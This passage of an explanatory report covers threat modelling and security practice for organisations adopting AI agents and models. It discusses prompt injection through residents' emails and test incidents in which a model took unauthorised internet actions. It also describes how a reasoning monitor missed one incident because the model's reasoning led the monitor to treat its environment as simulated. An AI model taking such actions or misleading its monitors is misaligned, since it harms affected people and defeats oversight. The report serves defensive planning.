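McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, describes the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. The Anthropic incidents largely support this, since Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident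 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. Most organisations that adopt an agent will also give it some connection to the outside world.

It makes sense for a buyer to put both kinds of harm in one threat model and record the cause separately. If the council's agent sends a resident's file to the wrong address, nobody will know at first whether a hidden instruction caused it. A limit on outgoing email would prevent it either way, but the investigation would depend on the cause. The council would search the incoming mail for an attack but would need the supplier's help to explain an unprompted action. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) similarly treats incident management as covering attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

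Some defences do work differently against an agent. The threat of prosecution may deter a fraudster, but it doesn't deter software. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks only actions, such as an attempt to contact an unlisted site, can't be misled by the model's reasoning.

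### Agent attacks in the NCSC principles and NIST's draft

The 2024 principles contain little about agents. Principle 1.1 treats prompt injection as a form of evasion, which fits the case of a chatbot giving a bad answer but doesn't lead a team to ask which tools the model could misuse, or whether the input could come from a web page the agent opened by itself.

NIST's November 2026 draft is a better starting point because it has a separate index of attacks on agents. A council and a supplier could use the entries to agree on which of these attacks the supplier has tested for. The wording may still change, so it would be better to wait for the final version before using it in a contract.

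The principles are broader than the draft in one respect, because Principle 1.2 covers unintentional failure, though in only a few words. Vassilev and colleagues organise the draft partly by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, so an incident like the one at PyPI has no obvious place in it. The council could use NIST's index to look for attacks and the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA for everything else.

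### When a hosted model changes

The council's test results apply only to the version of the agent it tested. A supplier can replace a hosted model's weights under the same name, compress the model to save money, or change the hidden instructions and filters around it, and the customer may not notice.

Such changes can greatly affect the risk. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This update would have helped a customer, but Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of these behaviours, so a customer can't assume that every new model will be safer than the one before. Filters are just as important. The filters supplied with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in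 depth, so a supplier that loosened its filters could raise the risk without changing the model.

NIST (2026) uses a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI to argue for continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The council can do some of this cheaply by adapting the housing association's repeated test of a hosted sorter to compare the agent's tool requests as well as its replies. Suppose it sends the agent 500 emails with hidden instructions each month, and the agent normally follows the instructions in 1% of them. If the council investigates whenever the agent follows the instructions in 11 or more emails, it will have a false alarm about once in 75 rounds. If an update raised the rate to 3%, the council would have about an 88% chance of noticing in the first round.

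Reopening the whole threat model after every update would take too long, and staff would soon stop doing it. The council could reopen it only when what the agent can read or do changes, since this alters the worst case, and repeat its tests after most other changes.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool or wider access | Reopen the threat model | A hijacked agent could do more damage |
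| The agent starts reading attachments or web pages | Reopen the threat model | More people can put text in front of it |
| The agent starts keeping notes between cases | Reopen the threat model | An instruction hidden in one email could affect later cases |
| The council removes a human check | Reopen the threat model | Other limits may have depended on it |
| The supplier changes the model or its filters | Repeat the tests; reopen if the agent's actions differ | The old results may no longer apply |
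| The supplier reports an incident | Check whether the same route exists at the council; reopen if it does | The original threat model may have missed it |

The council makes the first four changes itself, so it can require a review before anyone switches them on. But a supplier may add features by default, and an agent could suddenly gain a memory or a web browser. The council's own program should therefore block any tool that isn't on its approved list, including new ones.

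## Do organisations do this, and does it help?

Developers who publish their code seldom seem to check where a model came from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged and found the names of 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code, across 5,040 projects.

### Flagged models in public code

The flags came from Protect AI's database as of January 2026. They cover files that could run code when loaded, models that could run code when used, and hidden changes to a model's architecture. The researchers searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it.

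They then looked more closely at 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. One program turned each file into a graph of its operations and traced where the model's name was passed, for example to a function that downloads the model and then to one that loads it. Another program picked out the fragments that recurred most often. None of these fragments checked a hash, a signature or anything else about the model's identity. Where the code had an if-statement, it tested a practical condition, such as whether the file was already on the computer.

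The researchers also found 533 places where code loaded, without protection, a model flagged for a dangerous file. In 272 of these, the developer had used a function that offers no protection, and in the other 261 the developer had left out a protective setting or switched it off. Leaving the setting out may be harmless in newer software, because PyTorch has loaded only weights by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

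One flagged model, a small sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to the safetensors format. The warning is on the original model's page, so an engineer who downloads one of the remaining 20 may never see it.

These figures don't show that 5,040 projects are running malicious models. Scanners often flag harmless files, and the flagged model that appears most often is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A model's name in a file also doesn't prove that anyone loads it. On the other hand, the search missed names that a program assembles as it runs, and it couldn't cover private code, which is where most companies and councils would load a model.

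The finding that nobody checks is also weaker than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues kept only the 50 most common fragments for each framework, so they could easily have missed a check that appeared in only a handful of files. Their program discarded text values other than the model's name, so a developer who requested an exact revision would probably look the same as one who didn't. An organisation may also check a model by hand before any of this code runs.

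There is no matching figure for models without a flag, so it is impossible to tell whether the warnings put anyone off.

### What practitioners know and do

Lack of knowledge may be part of the explanation. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of their machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). In interviews by Boenisch and colleagues, cited in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of four common kinds of attack, including evasion and poisoning. Both sets of interviews are older than the NCSC principles, and engineers who knew nothing about evasion then have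 very likely heard of prompt injection by now.

The newest official British figures are from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by DSIT (the government's science and technology department) and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% (about 7% of all businesses) had practices or processes for managing AI's security risks. The share may be higher among businesses that already use AI, because those only considering it have less reason to have a process yet.

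Checks on suppliers were also uncommon. Only 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further down the supply chain. Among large businesses, 48% reviewed immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of the smallest. Asked where they went for cyber security advice, 1% of businesses named the NCSC. More may follow its advice through a consultant, but few small firms are likely to have read its machine-learning principles.

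Figures from the World Economic Forum look far better. In its 2026 survey, 64% of organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier; 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them once. The respondents were 804 executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and public-sector cyber security in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. Such respondents tend to work for organisations that take security seriously, whereas DSIT and the Home Office surveyed a representative sample of British organisations, down to the smallest. Among a housing association's suppliers, probably only the large ones resemble the organisations in the Forum's survey.

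Neither survey measured threat modelling, since an "assessment" could be anything from filling in a form to a week of workshops. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations in 2022 and 2023. All 13 valued threat modelling, both for finding threats and for getting developers to think about security. Their employers rarely made it compulsory, because staff feared that developers would then treat it as a formality.

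The follow-up was less impressive. Organisations mostly left it to each team, and several interviewees found it hard to track whether anyone had fixed the problems. Managers rarely attended the sessions, so the person who signs a contract with a model supplier may never hear the engineers' concerns. The interviewees were recruited through contacts of the Dutch government's cyber security centre and all worked on threat modelling, so the study can't show how common the practice is.

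An organisation can also do all of this properly and still miss much of the AI its staff use. The NCSC has warned that 71% of British employees have used AI tools without their employer's approval, according to SC Media UK's *UK's NCSC warns of security risks from unapproved AI tools*. The article doesn't identify the survey behind that number, which could include people who used such a tool only once. Even a much lower figure would be a problem for the housing association, because a clerk could paste tenants' letters into a free chatbot while the association spent a month deciding whether a supplier may see them.

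The NCSC advises employers to reduce this use, since blocking every tool is impractical, and to encourage staff to talk openly about what they use. A slow approval process could increase such use. A clerk who has to wait three months for an answer about a summarising tool will probably use one anyway. A rule issued the same day to cover the worst outcome, such as "no tenants' details in any tool we haven't approved", would do more good in those three months than an unfinished threat model.

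### How many threats does a team find?

Researchers have measured the results people get from STRIDE, the list of six kinds of threat that the council's team used. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years. The students worked in teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers. They applied STRIDE to each element of a data flow diagram, using Microsoft's catalogue of typical threats. In the third year, the system also had controls on who could log in and what they could do.

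Security experts then compared each team's report with the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
| Average working time per team | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

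The rate of 1.8 an hour leaves out the time that students spent writing up the threats. With that included, it falls to 0.9.

The share of threats the students missed is the most worrying result, particularly as they found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had overlooked. Spending longer didn't reliably help. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52.

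A second team might help more than extra hours. If two teams each missed 64% of threats independently, together they would miss only 41% (0.64 × 0.64). Teams with the same training will overlap more than that, but Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that the students kept forgetting in the two categories with the most omissions. This somewhat supports the usual advice to show a finished threat model to someone who didn't help make it.

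The study does not show that a professional team misses two thirds of the dangers in its system. The participants were students, and the experts counted every applicable entry in the catalogue equally, whether or not it could do serious damage. The count also depends on the catalogue being complete, but Microsoft wrote the catalogue for ordinary software.

The study had no comparison group, so it describes STRIDE but doesn't show whether it works better than thinking hard for the same number of hours. Later researchers have compared versions of STRIDE with each other. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), teams that worked through each element of the diagram found 2.5 correct threats an hour, and teams that worked through each interaction between elements found 3.57. Results varied too much between teams to establish whether one version was better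 or the two were about equally good.

Professionals made a different kind of mistake, which was to describe threats too vaguely. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team of car-industry experts used STRIDE and another used a variant that starts with the biggest risks. The STRIDE team wrote down 27 threats and the other team 13. The researchers judged none of the threats wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 didn't describe an attack or a weakness clearly enough to assess. That left 12 usable threats, against the other team's 13. One team per method is too few to show which method is better, but the result suggests counting only threats that somebody could act on. For example, the council's programmer could act on "A resident's email makes the model search other residents' records", but not on "Data leak from the model".

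### Threat models for systems that use AI

There is much less evidence about systems that contain a language model. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three methods designed for AI on a small company's software, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The software closely resembles the council's system and has 10 processes, three of them assisted by a language model.

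The researchers compared the results with a list of ten major risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The methods gave limited help with risks from the supply chain and risks involving people's behaviour. So they are weak on third-party models, where a buyer most needs them. A team that uses one of these methods should add its own questions about who trained the model and how the file reached the team.

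One case can't show how well the methods would work elsewhere, and the researchers applied the methods themselves. Seven of the company's developers then gave their opinions after reading a report of the results, which is easier than applying the methods.

A busy team may prefer to have a language model draft the threat model. This would take minutes, and the draft might well include threats new to the team. Researchers have tested parts of the job, but no published experiment seems to compare complete drafts with the work of experienced people. One obstacle is that there is no agreed way to assess the quality of a threat model, as *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a plan for such a tool, acknowledges.

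Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models, in 52 configurations, on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for the researchers to consider them reliable. The test is narrow, because a model could sort threats badly and still be good at suggesting them.

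Rating the threats may be a more serious weakness. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated cyber risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did. The experts could have been wrong, and newer models may behave differently. But if a council let a model both list and rate the threats, and the model rated them too low, nobody would look again at the threats at the bottom of the list.

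The nearest evidence on checking AI's work comes from penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. *Beyond Automation* (2026) found that language models helped testers produce more findings at little extra cost, but experts rejected 25.5% of the candidate findings from the 20 participants who had access to the models. All 20 used the models when writing their reports. A similar share of the threats from Scandariato's students were wrong, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

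The time saved therefore depends on how long the checking takes. If a model lists 100 threats and an engineer needs five minutes for each, the review takes more than eight hours. *Beyond Automation* recommends that tools link each finding to the evidence for it, which would shorten the review. The council could likewise ask for every threat in a draft to be tied to a named arrow on its diagram. The team would also do well to write its own list first, because people who start from a long, confidently worded draft may spend the meeting correcting it and never think of what it left out.

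### Does it prevent incidents?

No published study seems to link fewer security incidents to threat modelling of machine-learning models before adoption. The closest evidence is about ordinary computer security in New York.

*The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes work in 2017 with New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks. None of the 25 staff who took part had used a threat modelling method before. Each had an hour's class on Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, and then spent an hour applying it to their own job. The person using the method identifies the one asset that everything else depends on, works out what it needs to function, and asks who or what could take those things away.

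On average, the participants finished an analysis and a defence plan in 37 minutes. Their plans contained 147 measures. They said 33% of these were new to the organisation and 31% improved on something it already did. A month later, 20 of the 25 participants said they were using the ideas in their daily work.

After 120 days, the researchers examined logs and other records for some of the new measures. They credited the measures with blocking 541 intrusion attempts and stopping five privileged accounts from being hijacked. The city had also fixed three weaknesses that it hadn't known about in public-facing servers.

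These are real improvements, but the study can't show how many of them came from threat modelling. It had no comparison group, and an organisation that spends several months discussing its weaknesses with visiting researchers might fix some of them whatever method it used. Some of the 541 attempts would also have failed without the new measures. Stevens and colleagues describe their work as a case study, and it didn't involve choosing a model.

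A proper test would need to be very large. Suppose 3% of organisations that adopt a model have a serious incident within a year, and threat modelling halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,500 organisations that did threat modelling and 1,500 that didn't. They would also need all 3,000 to notice their incidents and report them honestly. Researchers understandably count threats and ask for opinions instead.

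### Would basic security be a better use of the time?

Even if all of this is right, most organisations may have more urgent work to do, and figures from DSIT and the Home Office support that view quite well. Only 47% of British businesses require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity in addition to a password. In one year, 38% of businesses experienced phishing, while 3% suffered a cyber crime that didn't involve phishing. For a company without two-factor authentication, a week spent introducing it would almost certainly prevent more harm than a week spent considering how a model might be backdoored.

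The New York study also partly supports the sceptic. Seven participants recommended multi-factor login, and the city tried it on 80 accounts. Other measures included removing access that staff no longer needed and testing whether backup sites worked. Any competent checklist would have included these measures. The NCSC's observation that AI-assisted attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses also gives the sceptic some support.

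Before the study, New York's staff already relied on checklists in the form of industry guidelines, and on products that complied with them, but the gaps were still there. Threat modelling seems to have helped staff see which basic measures were missing and why their work depended on them. This may be one of its main benefits, even if the resulting list looks obvious afterwards.

Basic security also doesn't address some of the risks of adopting a model. Two-factor login won't stop the council's model from following instructions in a resident's email, because the resident never logs in. Installing software updates promptly won't recover a year of tenants' letters once a supplier has trained a model on them. National figures are a poor guide to how often such things happen, since the survey counts only breaches that an organisation noticed, and nothing alerts an organisation when a tenant's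 letter ends up in someone else's training data.

A short threat model also costs little. Half a day for six people at £25 an hour comes to £600. By the council's guesses, giving the model only the sender's record cut expected losses by about £175,000 a year, so the meeting would be worth holding even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of revealing the flaw that this change fixed. The guesses could be badly wrong, but only a very large error would change that conclusion. The argument is much weaker for the 74 hours that Scandariato's students spent in the third year, especially if nobody follows up the results.

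An organisation with one engineer should therefore put the basics in place first, since it can tell that it needs them without a threat model. Before it signs a contract for a model, it should still spend an afternoon considering what would be hard to undo: what data leaves the organisation, what the model can access, and who would notice if it went wrong.
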